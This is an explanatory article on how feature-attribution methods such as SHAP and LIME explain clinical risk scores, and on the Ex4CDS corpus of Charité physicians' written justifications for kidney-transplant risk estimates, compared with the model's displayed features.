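# Feature-based explanations of clinical risk models and how physicians justify risk estimates

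## What does a feature-based explanation of a risk score say?

A clinical risk model is a program that turns a patient's recorded data into a score or a probability for a future event, called the endpoint, such as death within 28 days or rejection of a transplanted kidney within 90 days. Each input is a feature, such as the patient's age or the latest value of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Doctors have used small risk models for decades, mostly point scores that they can add up by hand. Machine-learning models are far bigger, and a doctor who sees "40%" on a screen cannot work out from the formula how the model produced that number. The usual remedy is to show feature attributions, which are numbers that indicate how much each feature contributed to the output.

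### From the hospital record to a score

The input to a risk model is normally one row of a table, with a column for each feature, such as age, sex, diagnoses, current drugs and the latest laboratory values. It rarely includes free text. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies that predicted the outcomes of surgery from hospital records. Of these, 178 used tables of this kind and seven used text such as admission notes.

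Gradient-boosted tree models are a common way to turn the row into a probability. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, counted boosting as the main method in 44 of 75 studies of sepsis, the organ failure that a severe infection can cause. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether creatinine is above 2 mg/dl and, if so, whether the patient is over 60. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so the training program builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. For a new patient, the model adds up the numbers from the leaves the patient reaches, one in each tree, and a fixed formula turns the total into a probability. Each step is simple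 arithmetic, but nobody can grasp the whole model, because creatinine may appear in a hundred trees, each time combined with different features.

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it scores a patient who went on to have the event above a patient who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure often drops on data from other sources. Mazza and colleagues cite a boosted-tree model for sepsis with acute respiratory failure that reached 0.812 on its training data and 0.714 on patients from another database. AUC-ROC also measures only ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A doctor who wants to act on a single "40%" therefore also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that about 40 in 100 patients who get that score should have the event. Only 38 of the 75 sepsis studies reported on calibration. An attribution method doesn't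 correct poor calibration, since it divides up the model's output whether or not that output is accurate.

### One patient or all patients

A global explanation describes which features influence the model's predictions across all patients, and a local explanation describes one prediction for one patient. The two look different but are easy to confuse.

A global explanation is usually shown as a ranked bar chart or a "beeswarm" plot, in which each feature has a row of dots, one for each patient. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of studies on lifestyle and health, found that these two plots were the most common and typically showed 20 features. A clinician is likely to see such a chart in the published paper or on an information page about the score, and the chart is the same for every patient.

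A local explanation is shown beside the risk score. Its full form is a waterfall plot, which starts at the average risk and moves right or left for each feature until it reaches the patient's own risk. In an invented example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10%, age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4, current medication subtracts 1, and the patient's risk is 15%. A ward screen often has room only for a short list of the top few features and their values, perhaps with a coloured bar to show whether each raises or lowers the risk. Physicians at the Charité hospital in Berlin used a dashboard of this general type for kidney-transplant patients. Each feature is a column in the model's input table, so a rising trend or an absent fever can appear only if someone built a column for it.

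A feature's rank in the global chart is a poor guide to its rank in the local list. If one patient in 200 has a rare disease that steeply raises the model's risk estimate, the disease will rank low when averaged over all patients but may rank first for a patient who has it. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) studied falls among 245,614 people over 50. They computed attributions separately for a high-risk and a low-risk group because population averages can hide what matters in a subgroup.

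### Shapley values

Say that the model's average output is 10% and its output for this patient is 40%. Somehow the attributions have to share out the 30 points in between. What makes this awkward is that features act together, so the credit due to one depends on which others are already in the picture. Game theorists had met the same problem with players who earn a sum jointly. Lloyd Shapley's rule of 1953 lets the players join one at a time, credits each with the rise in the total on arrival, and takes the mean over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gathered several earlier uses of this rule for predictions into one method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In symbols, feature *i* receives

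$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average output given only the patient's values for the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

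Two features can be considered in only two orders. For example, the features might be creatinine and C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, both high in this patient. The average risk is 10%. The estimated risk is 22% given only the creatinine, 16% given only the CRP, and 40% given both.

| Order in which the values come in | Credit to creatinine | Credit to CRP |
|---|---|---|
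| Creatinine first | 12 points (10 to 22) | 18 points (22 to 40) |
| CRP first | 24 points (16 to 40) | 6 points (10 to 16) |
| Mean of the two orders | 18 points | 12 points |

The screen therefore shows creatinine +18 and CRP +12, and with the average of 10 they make 40. Creatinine alone adds 12 points and CRP alone adds 6. The remaining 12 of the 30 points above the average arise only when both are high. Shapley's rule gives half of these 12 points to each feature, and the output does not show that they are shared.

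A second model, in which the features do not interact, shows this loss. High creatinine always adds 18 points and high CRP always adds 12. Its explanation for our patient is identical to the first model's. But if the patient's CRP were normal, the first model's output would fall from 40% to 22%, and the second model's only to 28%. A doctor who reads "+12" as the number of points the estimate would fall with a normal CRP is therefore right only about the second model.

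Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with a uniqueness theorem. Among all explanations that consist of a baseline plus one number per feature, only the Shapley values have three properties: the attributions add up to the output exactly (local accuracy), a feature missing from the input gets zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't shrink (consistency). This theorem is why many medical papers treat SHAP as the principled option. But it assumes that an explanation gives each feature a single number, and doesn't show that single numbers can capture what the model does. In the example above, they could not.

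The formula also doesn't specify how to treat a value as unknown when the model needs every column filled. The common approach is to substitute values from a set of background patients and average the results. If the substitution ignores correlations between features, it may create unrealistic patients, such as one with very high creatinine and perfect kidney filtration. Accounting for those correlations can instead give credit to a feature the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that this is a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and that neither is always correct. The number of groups is another obstacle, since 30 features form more than a billion. For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm avoids this problem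 by working on the trees directly. *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*, a study of patients who had lost a kidney to cancer surgery, describes it as fast and precise.

### LIME, built-in importance and how common SHAP is

The best-known alternative is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them, and gives the most weight to the copies most like the patient. It then fits a simple linear equation that approximates the model for patients like this one, and the equation's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of weights makes this sort of regression return the Shapley values. LIME sets its own weights by a rule of thumb, and the resulting numbers need not add up to the model's output. LIME also alters the copies at random,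 so a second run gives somewhat different coefficients. When Patel compared LIME with a sampling version of SHAP on census income data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run.

Tree models have built-in importance scores, which differ from SHAP values although both appear in similar bar charts. A feature's built-in score adds up how much the feature improved the sorting of past cases during training, over every split that used it. The score describes the model as a whole and is not measured in points of risk. It also has no sign, as Dong and colleagues point out, so a long bar for age does not show whether age raises or lowers the risk. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a heart-disease study, used SHAP because the built-in scores cannot supply attributions for an individual patient.

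Among clinical studies that explain their models, SHAP is now the most common method in most fields. Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 64 reported an explanation method, most often SHAP, but usually as a global ranking and seldom in a form a doctor could use for an individual patient. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that SHAP with tree ensembles was the most common combination for tabular health records. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, of which only 13 used explanation tools. All 13 used SHAP, and one also used LIME.

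The share of studies that explain their models varies widely, so findings from intensive care should not be generalised. Dong and colleagues, whose search ended in June 2023, found explanations in 56 of 190 surgical studies, 26 of them with SHAP. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports an explicit explanation method in 16 of 169 studies, and SHAP in seven. Feature-importance rankings, an older method, are still more common than SHAP in end-of-life care, where *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* lists 45 studies with such rankings and nine with SHAP.

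Two attribution methods can also rank the features differently for the same prediction, even when both work correctly. In a linear model, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value, whereas LIME, in the setting Patel used, reports something close to the coefficient itself. If creatinine has the largest coefficient and the patient's creatinine is average, LIME ranks it first and SHAP gives it zero. Patel cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which methods frequently disagreed about a single prediction and practitioners resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules. Global rankings also differ. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of loan defaults, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

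### What an attribution asserts

An attribution of +18 for creatinine means that this patient's creatinine raised the model's output by 18 points relative to a chosen baseline, averaged over the orders in which the patient's values could be added. The attribution depends on that baseline and describes only the model, and both facts matter more than they appear to from a short list on a screen.

The baseline is usually the mean prediction over the background patients. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) defines it this way for its model of which donated kidneys go unused. Changing the background changes the explanation, even for the same model and patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues show a waterfall plot for a person in a heart-disease dataset whose predicted risk is 19 points, or about 36%, below average, which implies an average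 near 53% and a risk of roughly a third for this person. A one-in-three chance of heart disease is high, but the plot mostly shows reasons why the score is low, chiefly the type of chest pain, because the comparison group's average risk is even higher. In the falls study by Yan and colleagues, where the mean age was 67, age lowered the predicted risk for people below about 65 and raised it for those above. Against a baseline of all adults, an age of 60 would presumably have raised the predicted risk.

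How developers encode a feature also affects the explanation. Patel kept a trained model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, had a large change in SHAP values while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, so the encoding matters less to a reader who looks only at which features rank highest than to one who reads the values.

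An attribution does not identify causes in the patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that gave people with asthma a lower risk of complications. Asthma is not protective; these patients had fewer complications because they had received more aggressive care. A correct attribution for an asthmatic patient would show asthma lowering the risk score. This would be true of the model, but dangerous if a doctor took it as a reason to send the patient home. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder inflammation, reports a less dramatic case. SHAP identified low potassium or sodium as an important predictor, present in 87.7% of patients with the condition and 48.1% of those without. The low values may come from the severity of the illness, from treatment, or from when the blood was drawn.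 Correcting the potassium would change the model's output, but finding out whether it would help the gallbladder requires a different kind of study.

Attributions are even harder to interpret when several features carry the same information. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* gives the example of bilirubin, which can enter a model both on its own and as part of composite liver scores. Its contribution is then split across several features, and the split may be unstable.

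### Faithful, plausible, justified

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a knowledgeable reader. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the two conflict. Developers trained a model to predict death in intensive care from a great many recorded variables, without selecting among them first, and one of the strong predictors was a visit from a priest. For a patient who has had such a visit, a faithful explanation ranks it near the top. An intensive-care doctor will find that absurd as a medical reason, since a priest tends to come when everyone already expects the death. A list with high lactate and falling blood pressure would be far more plausible, but less faithful if the visit is what raised the score. It would also hide what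 the doctor most needs to find out, which is that the score depends on other people's judgement that the patient is dying.

SHAP values are faithful to the model in the limited sense that they add up to its output. They don't show how the features combine, and some of the comparisons used to calculate them may involve patients who could not exist. Abgrall and colleagues warn that methods that explain a model after the fact may rely on different features than the model does. This warning seems to apply more to LIME, which uses a substitute equation, than to TreeSHAP, but it can also apply to SHAP calculations that follow the correlations in the data.

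A justification, by contrast, consists of the reasons a person gives to support an estimate, whether or not those reasons produced it. Abgrall and colleagues note that decisions such as whom to admit to intensive care often rest partly on intuition or on biases that the doctor is unaware of. A doctor might see a grey, sweating man, decide within seconds that he is in danger, and then write in the notes that his lactate is 4 and his blood pressure is falling. The note may be an excellent justification, because a colleague can check both values and agree that they call for admission, even though it is an incomplete and perhaps wrong explanation of how the doctor reached the decision.

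## How do physicians justify a risk estimate?

Hospital notes record what a doctor found and did, but seldom why the doctor would put a patient's risk at 20% rather than 60%, so anyone who wants those reasons has to ask for them. For *An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support*, Roller, Burchardt and colleagues asked eight physicians at the Charité, who estimated the risks of kidney-transplant patients and justified every estimate in writing. The paper was published in June 2022 together with these justifications, a collection named *Ex4CDS*. In the collection's online repository, the researchers describe the texts as explanations, "or more precisely justifications".

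### Eight physicians, 120 patients, 720 notes

A person with a transplanted kidney takes drugs that suppress the immune system for as long as the kidney works. With too little suppression the body may reject the organ, and with too much an ordinary infection can become dangerous. The physicians therefore estimated each patient's risk of three endpoints within the next 90 days: rejection, loss of the transplant (graft loss) and infection. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for detection of patients* (Roller, Mayrdorfer et al., 2022) counts a graft as lost when the patient starts dialysis or receives another transplant, and excludes patients who die with a working kidney. *When performance is not enough* (Roller, Burchardt et al., 2023) sets the threshold for infection at 100 mg/l of CRP, compared with a normal value below 5. The physicians knew these definitions, which may be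 one reason why they mentioned CRP so often.

Each case was a real patient from the hospital's transplant database, assessed as of a particular date. A physician had up to 30 minutes to read the patient's whole history up to that date, including discharge summaries and years of laboratory results, much of which the risk model could not use. The physician then scored each endpoint from 0 to 100 and wrote a few words or sentences to justify the score. Four of the eight physicians were junior, meaning they had not finished specialist training. The other four were specialists in internal medicine or nephrology (kidney medicine).

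Each of the eight physicians assessed 15 patients unaided and later 15 others with the help of the model, whose dashboard showed a risk score, a traffic light and the most influential features. Each of the 120 patients was assessed once in each round, by a different physician each time. With one note for each of three endpoints, the two rounds produced 720 notes.

The patients were sicker than those in an ordinary clinic. A random sample of 120 cases would have contained very few rejections and graft losses, so the researchers sampled cases to include each endpoint at least 20 times. Infections followed in 38 of the 120 cases (32%), compared with about 12% of the database entries. The physicians knew that the frequencies might be unrealistic but not by how much. The corpus therefore contains more notes expressing worry than the same doctors would write in normal practice.

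### Turning notes into counts

On a first reading, Roller and colleagues found that the notes consisted of past events, a description of the current situation, and an outlook or conclusion, in any order and often mixed together. Most notes described the current situation. Because free text is hard to quantify, the researchers then designed a scheme for marking up phrases in several layers.

One layer marks whether an event is over, began in the past and still holds, belongs to the present, or lies in the future. Another layer classifies the things mentioned, which the researchers call entities. The main types are conditions (diseases and symptoms), laboratory values, medications, processes such as blood pressure, positive states of health, measurements and times. Three types are specific to transplants: the patient's age, the donor's age and the time since the operation, each graded high,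 middle or low. Links join entities that belong together, so that "rising" attaches to creatinine and not to another value in the same sentence.

The factuality layer records whether a finding is there. NegEx, a widely used program for clinical text, sorts findings into affirmed, negated and possible. Roller and colleagues wanted finer distinctions, so their scheme has six values: present, negated, speculated, unlikely, minor (present, but slight) and possible in future. "Present" is the default and gets no mark.

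In the last layer, annotators marked whether each statement raised or lowered the estimated risk, and whether it named a risk factor or a symptom. A risk factor helps to cause or prevent the endpoint, whereas a symptom results from it. Strong immunosuppression and fever both make a doctor consider an infection more likely, but only immunosuppression is a cause. Lowering the dose of the immunosuppressive drug changes the risk of infection, while reducing the fever with paracetamol does not affect the infection. The SHAP values described earlier do not distinguish risk factors from symptoms.

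An invented note on infection shows the layers at work: "Urinary tract infection in March. Currently no fever, CRP normal. Strong immunosuppression."

| Phrase | Entities | Time | Factuality | Effect on risk | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection in March | Condition, time | Past | Present (no mark) | Raises | Risk factor |
| Currently no fever | Time, condition | Present | Negated | Lowers | Symptom |
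| CRP normal | Laboratory value, health state | Present | Present (no mark) | Lowers | Symptom |
| Strong immunosuppression | Measurement, medication | Present | Present (no mark) | Raises | Risk factor |

Software drafted the entity labels, the links and some of the negations. Two physicians then each corrected the complete set and added the marks for time and for effect on risk. The paper's first author settled their disagreements. The two physicians' entity labels agreed with a mean F1 of 0.825, measured word by word, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the first physician's labelled words that the second labelled the same way, and the share of the second's that the first labelled the same way.

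This is good agreement for text so full of abbreviations, but it would probably have been lower if the physicians had started from scratch. Both worked from the same machine-made draft, and any draft label that neither of them changed counts as agreement. The figure also covers only the entities. Roller and colleagues do not report agreement for the marks that show whether a statement raises or lowers the risk, or whether it names a cause or a symptom, and these require more medical judgement than deciding that creatinine is a laboratory value.

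### What the physicians wrote about

The notes are short, averaging 18.6 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks) with a standard deviation of 11.5. Notes on graft loss are the longest, at 20.6 tokens, followed by rejection at 19.3 and infection at 16.0. Almost 80% of the words carry content, so there are few articles, conjunctions or other words that would link the findings into an argument. The notes read like ordinary clinical notes, and the reader has to supply most of the reasoning. For example, a physician who writes "creatinine stable, no DSA" under a rejection score of 5 doesn't state that rejection usually raises creatinine, or that donor-specific antibodies (DSA), which target the donor's tissue, often precede it.

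Creatinine is the most frequent term, with 176 mentions, followed by immunosuppression (73), CRP (65), proteinuria, or protein in the urine (61), "currently" (60), donor-specific antibodies (54), transplant function (54) and rejection (52). Most of these could be input features in a risk model. "Stable" appears twice among the ten most frequent terms, with 64 mentions in one form and 42 in another, because German adjectives change their endings. Its combined 106 mentions make it second only to creatinine. Doctors judge stability by looking at several values over time and deciding that the differences between them don't matter, so it is not itself a laboratory measurement.

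Conditions are the most common type of entity, with 1,296 mentions, followed by laboratory values. The mix varies by endpoint. Notes on infection refer more to conditions, while notes on rejection and graft loss refer more to laboratory values, measurements and the state of the patient or the kidney. This makes medical sense because infections often cause symptoms, whereas a kidney can fail for months before the patient notices much. The annotators also drew 692 links to measurements, 397 to states and 343 to times. Laboratory values in these notes therefore tend to be qualified, and the qualification often determines whether a value counts for or against the patient.

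Although their justifications are short, physicians also often mention what is absent or uncertain. Of the corpus's 570 marks of factuality, 318 (55.8%) are negations, 111 are speculations, 89 concern possible future events, 32 describe something as minor and 20 describe something as unlikely. Roughly three-quarters of the marks apply to conditions and 16% to laboratory values.

Bin Sumait, Gabryszak and colleagues (2023) later used the corpus in *Factuality Detection using Machine Translation*. They sorted its conditions into 892 affirmed, 225 negated and 179 possible, counting unlikely and future conditions as possible. These add up to the same 1,296. About 69% of the conditions that the physicians named were therefore plainly present, about one in six were absent, and about one in seven were suspected, doubted or feared for the future.

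### From low scores to high scores

Roller and colleagues also sorted the notes by the score that the physician had given. The averages below are per note.

| Score | Notes | Tokens | Statements that raise the risk | Statements that lower the risk | Risk factors | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 217 | 17.9 | 1.04 | 1.91 | 1.86 | 1.37 |
| 26–50 | 94 | 18.7 | 1.97 | 1.04 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
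| 51–75 | 47 | 19.6 | 2.96 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 76–100 | 75 | 20.1 | 3.58 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 2.10 |

As expected, notes with higher scores contain more alarming statements, but they also contain far fewer reassuring ones. A physician who gives a low score mentions, on average, about two reassuring facts and one that supports a higher score. At the top of the scale, only one reassuring fact appears in every ten notes. Few patients in a transplant clinic can have nothing in their favour, so physicians who gave high scores presumably left such facts out. Perhaps they thought these facts irrelevant given the danger, or saw no point in listing arguments against their own score. The notes don't show which, but either way a high-scoring note is a poor record of what the physician knew.

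In the two right-hand columns, the number of risk factors hardly changes from the lowest scores to the highest, and is even slightly lower at the top, while the number of symptoms rises by about half, from 1.37 to 2.10. (The paper labels the last column "finding", which appears to be the scheme's "symptom".) Very high scores seem to go more with signs that the kidney is already failing or the infection is already under way than with a longer list of predispositions. But the columns count a statement as a risk factor whether it raises or lowers the risk, so harmful factors may replace protective ones at higher scores without changing the total much.

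Physicians also name fewer conditions and more positive states of health, such as good transplant function, in low-scoring notes. In high-scoring notes, they quote more measurements and mention medications less.

The table's four bands account for only 433 of the 720 notes, and Roller and colleagues do not explain the difference in the paper or on the repository page. The average length across the four bands, weighted by the number of notes, is 18.62 tokens, exactly the average the paper reports for the whole corpus. Either the other 287 notes happen to have the same average length, or the published length figures were also calculated from only the 433. The trend from reassuring to alarming statements is so steep that the missing notes would be unlikely to reverse it, though they could change the individual averages.

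### Six ways to support a score

Besides counting, Roller and colleagues describe six recurring patterns in the notes. They don't say how often each occurs, and a single note can combine several. The patterns differ mainly in how far the writer goes beyond reporting the record to making a judgement.

In **explicit description**, the pattern closest to the patient's record, the physician names a parameter and its value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 125. A reader can check the number in seconds but needs to know how to interpret it. This pattern also most resembles a list of features on a dashboard.

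**Tendencies and fluctuations** describe how a value has changed over time. The 2023 paper by Roller and colleagues gives the example of a laboratory value that has been rising for the last few months. A creatinine of 2.0 mg/dl may be a good sign if the patient had 3.0 in the spring, but a bad sign if the patient had 1.2. To summarize a series of measurements as a trend, the physician has to decide how far back to look, which outliers to ignore, and how steep a slope is worth mentioning.

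**Factuality** covers statements that a symptom, an abnormal laboratory value or a drug is absent, as well as suspicions and possible future events. Writing "no fever" is useful only if the reader might have expected a fever. A patient lacks thousands of symptoms, and the physician mentions only the two or three whose absence bears on this endpoint. Each of the 318 negations in the corpus therefore also reflects a judgment about relevance.

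In a **comparison with a norm**, the physician describes a value as, for example, "above the norm" or "borderline", either instead of the number or alongside it. The reader then doesn't have to recall the normal range, which can depend on age, sex and the individual patient. Leaving out the number loses information, because a CRP of 8 and a CRP of 80 are both above the norm.

**Interpretation of facts** means calling a value good, bad or stable, which is different from comparing it with a norm. Many people with a transplanted kidney have a creatinine above the normal range for years, and a doctor may reasonably call such a value stable, or even good, for a transplant of that age. Two competent physicians can agree on the value but disagree about what to call it. Roller and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on medical guidelines and the physician's own experience.

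In a **high-level interpretation**, the physician judges the patient as a whole instead of citing individual values, as in "good general condition" or "fit patient". The 2023 paper also includes the remark that a patient does not seem to be adherent, meaning that the patient probably isn't taking the drugs as prescribed. For a transplant patient, this can matter more than any laboratory value because missed doses raise the risk of rejection. A physician might infer nonadherence from erratic drug levels, missed appointments and a sentence in an old discharge letter, without necessarily mentioning any of them in the note.

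One physician justified a risk score of 90 with only the words "Risk results from anamnesis (case history)." In effect, this refers the reader to the patient's file. Roller and colleagues assume the physician thought the situation and its risk factors were obvious. The note may be enough for a colleague with the same file open, but it gives anyone else no justification for a score near the top of the scale. An annotator looking for facts that raise the risk will find almost nothing to mark in it, so the counts in the corpus don't measure how strong a case the physician believed there was.

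The note also shows how much a justification depends on its intended reader. Roller and colleagues suppose that this reader may be a peer. A physician justifying the same score to a patient, a nurse or a court would surely have written more, and made different points. The corpus documents how nephrologists in an experiment briefly justify a score to people who know the field.

### Differences between physicians

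Physicians' average note lengths range from about 9 tokens to about 28. Nearly all of this threefold difference must come from the physicians rather than their patients, because the researchers assigned patients at random and each physician wrote up to 90 notes. With a standard deviation of 11.5 tokens among notes, chance differences between patients would typically change a physician's average by only a token or two.

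It is harder to say how much the physicians' justifications differ in kind than in length. Roller and colleagues write in 2023 that justifications vary strongly with the physician, the endpoint and the score. In the paper on the corpus, they contrast a formal checklist with a global estimate and conclude that no single blueprint for an ideal explanation will suit everyone. They expect the choice to be a matter of personal taste. This is plausible, but length is the only measure they report by physician, so readers cannot tell whether the terse physician used fewer negations than the others, used more words like "stable", or just left out the verbs.

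Different physicians assessed each patient in the study's two rounds, so there should be two notes for each patient and endpoint, written by people who read the same file. If one wrote about a rising creatinine and the other about good general condition, that would show how much the reasons depend on the writer. Roller and colleagues report no such comparison, and it would be flawed because one of the two physicians had also seen the model's output. Divard, Raynaud and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Comparison of artificial intelligence and human-based prediction and stratification of the risk*, where nine physicians, from residents to professors, each reviewed the same 400 transplant records and predicted long-term graft failure. If physicians justified their estimates under such a design, researchers could compare nine sets of reasons for each patient.

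### The influence of the model and the setting

Physicians wrote half of the 720 notes with a risk score and a list of influential features in front of them, which matters for any claim about how doctors justify their own estimates. Roller and colleagues found that physicians' scores were closer to the model's when they could see its score, with the standard deviation of the difference falling from 31 points to 24. The model may also have influenced the reasons physicians gave, since seeing "last creatinine value" on the dashboard gives them one more reason to mention creatinine.

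The physicians also used the dashboard in different ways. According to the 2023 paper by Roller and colleagues, some noted their own prediction first and then treated the model as a second opinion. Others looked at the model's result first and challenged it with the evidence in the file. The second group's notes may contain arguments against the model that they would not have written unprompted. The published counts pool the two rounds, so the size of these effects can't be determined from the paper. The dashboard probably made the physicians' reasons more like the model's. If so, the unaided notes would differ more from a list of features than the corpus as a whole does, but this is a guess until someone analyses the rounds separately.

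The study's setting limits how widely its findings apply. All eight physicians worked from one hospital's unusually detailed database, and eight people are too few to represent nephrologists, let alone doctors in emergency or intensive care. They wrote in German, and their clipped style may reflect the conventions of German hospital notes as much as the way they think. They also never met the patients. Roller and colleagues point out that medical decisions depend partly on conversations with patients and nurses, which databases record only in part. A doctor at the bedside could have written that the patient looked grey or seemed confused about his tablets. It is notable that the physicians judged patients' overall condition at all, since they had only the file.

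### Later use of the corpus

Since 2022, other researchers have used Ex4CDS mainly to test software that reads clinical text. Bin Sumait and colleagues trained a language model on machine-translated English hospital text to classify whether a German note affirms, denies or merely suspects a condition, then tested it on the Charité notes. It reached an F1 of 0.90 for negated conditions but only 0.47 for possible ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.26 for the older rule-based NegEx. Doctors can deny a symptom with a handful of words such as "no" and "without", but they hedge in many ways, and the merged category of possible conditions included both "unlikely" and "might still happen". Adding German cancer records to the training data raised the score for possible conditions to 0.61. A simple automatic count of the hedges in physicians' justifications would therefore have missed or misread many of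 them, which is a reason to prefer the slower manual annotation that Roller and colleagues chose.

In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 large language models on 59 sources of clinical text, including this corpus. They describe the corpus as 720 annotated justifications, which is the number implied by the original study's design, so their description doesn't explain the figure of 433. Their benchmark measures how well a model can process the notes and provides no evidence about whether other physicians would write similar ones.

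No published study seems to have repeated the exercise with other doctors, another hospital or another disease. Work on the Charité's risk model turned instead to randomised trials. *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care* (2024) is the protocol for a trial of a later version, and *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) compares usual care after a kidney transplant with care in which physicians also see a model's estimate of graft loss. Such trials can show whether a system helps patients, but they are not designed to collect a written reason for every score, so the notes of these eight physicians remain the main evidence of that kind.

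## What did the model name as its reasons in the same study?

In the second round of the Charité study, the physicians saw a risk score for each endpoint and the features that had influenced it most. These are the closest thing the model has to a justification. In their paper on the corpus, Roller and colleagues compared these features with what the physicians had written.

### The model and its inputs

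The risk model used gradient-boosted trees, with a separate set for each endpoint. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* (Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues, 2022) gives its size as 300 trees, each at most three questions deep. Each tree therefore has at most seven questions, the whole set has at most 2,100, and each leaf depends on at most three features. The model is small by current standards, and training it took two and a half minutes. The team wanted a simple first version they could build on the hospital's own computers.

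The model received about 300 features, covering demographic data, laboratory values, vital signs, diagnoses, and drugs and changes to them. For many measurements, it received the last two values. The developers also computed some features themselves, such as the mean of a laboratory value, the slope between successive values, the time since the last rejection, and the number of values measured recently. One feature recorded whether CRP was outside the normal range. The model therefore had at least some information about the trends and comparisons with a norm that physicians like to write about.

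It is less clear whether the model used any text. The paper on the corpus says that the model did not consider textual information such as clinical notes, but *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* lists single-word features "taken from findings or diagnoses" among the 300. Both statements can be true if the words came from short database fields rather than notes or discharge letters, though neither paper explains the difference.

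The score also isn't quite a probability. Before training, the developers discarded most cases without an event, so that one in four of the remaining cases had one, a much larger share than in the full database. A model trained on such data tends to give scores that are too high to read as percentages unless someone corrects them afterwards. The physicians, however, gave their estimates as percentages.

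### The dashboard

For each endpoint, the dashboard plotted the patient's risk score over the past year as a curve against green, yellow and red zones, with a red arrow marking the latest score. The developers set the zone borders using a separate group of patients. They placed the yellow border to favour catching patients who would have the event, even if that meant more false alarms, and the red border to favour avoiding false alarms.

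The dashboard also listed the most important global and local features. Roller and colleagues call this "a simple and pragmatic solution" in their paper on the infection model. They do not name the method that selected the local features, so the physicians may not have seen SHAP values.

### What mattered across all patients

The published global lists give five features for each endpoint, with a number for the importance of each.

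| Graft loss | Rejection | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| Months since transplantation (35.12) | Last creatinine value (12.78) | Infections in the last 180 days (8.75) |
| Number of transplantations (23.76) | Months since transplantation (7.66) | Days since the last laboratory value (7.67) |
| Last creatinine value (8.99) | Rejection in the last 180 days (6.69) | CRP outside the norm (6.42) |
| Days since transplantation (3.04) | Days since transplantation (6.69) | Infections in the last 360 days (6.41) |
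| Estimated kidney filtration rate (2.26) | Number of laboratory values in the last 60 days (3.18) | Last value of "rdweb", apparently a measure of variation in red-cell size (6.28) |

*Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* gives 7.26 instead of 6.69 for a recent rejection. One of these values is probably a copying error, but the order is the same with either.

The papers don't state the unit of the importance scores, but the software library's built-in scores suggest they are percentages of a total. If so, the top five features account for 73% of the total importance in the graft-loss model, but only about 37% in the rejection model and 36% in the infection model. The graft-loss model would then depend mostly on how long ago the transplantation was and how many the patient has had, which a doctor can look up quickly but can't treat.

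Time since transplantation appears twice in two of the lists, once in months and once in days, so the importance the model assigns to it is split between two columns. For rejection, the two values add up to 14.35, more than the 12.78 for creatinine. A physician who read the dashboard from the top would have thought creatinine was the leading factor for rejection, but a model with one column for time might well have ranked time above creatinine.

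### What appeared for individual patients

Roller and colleagues also counted how often each feature appeared among the top five local features across 720 predictions. The ten most frequent were body size (134 appearances); diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two readings (118); the last creatinine value (94); the number of hospital stays in the past year (67); mean CRP (59); current weight (57); a laboratory value coded "hsthp", apparently urea (55); age (54); mean creatinine (53); and body temperature (48).

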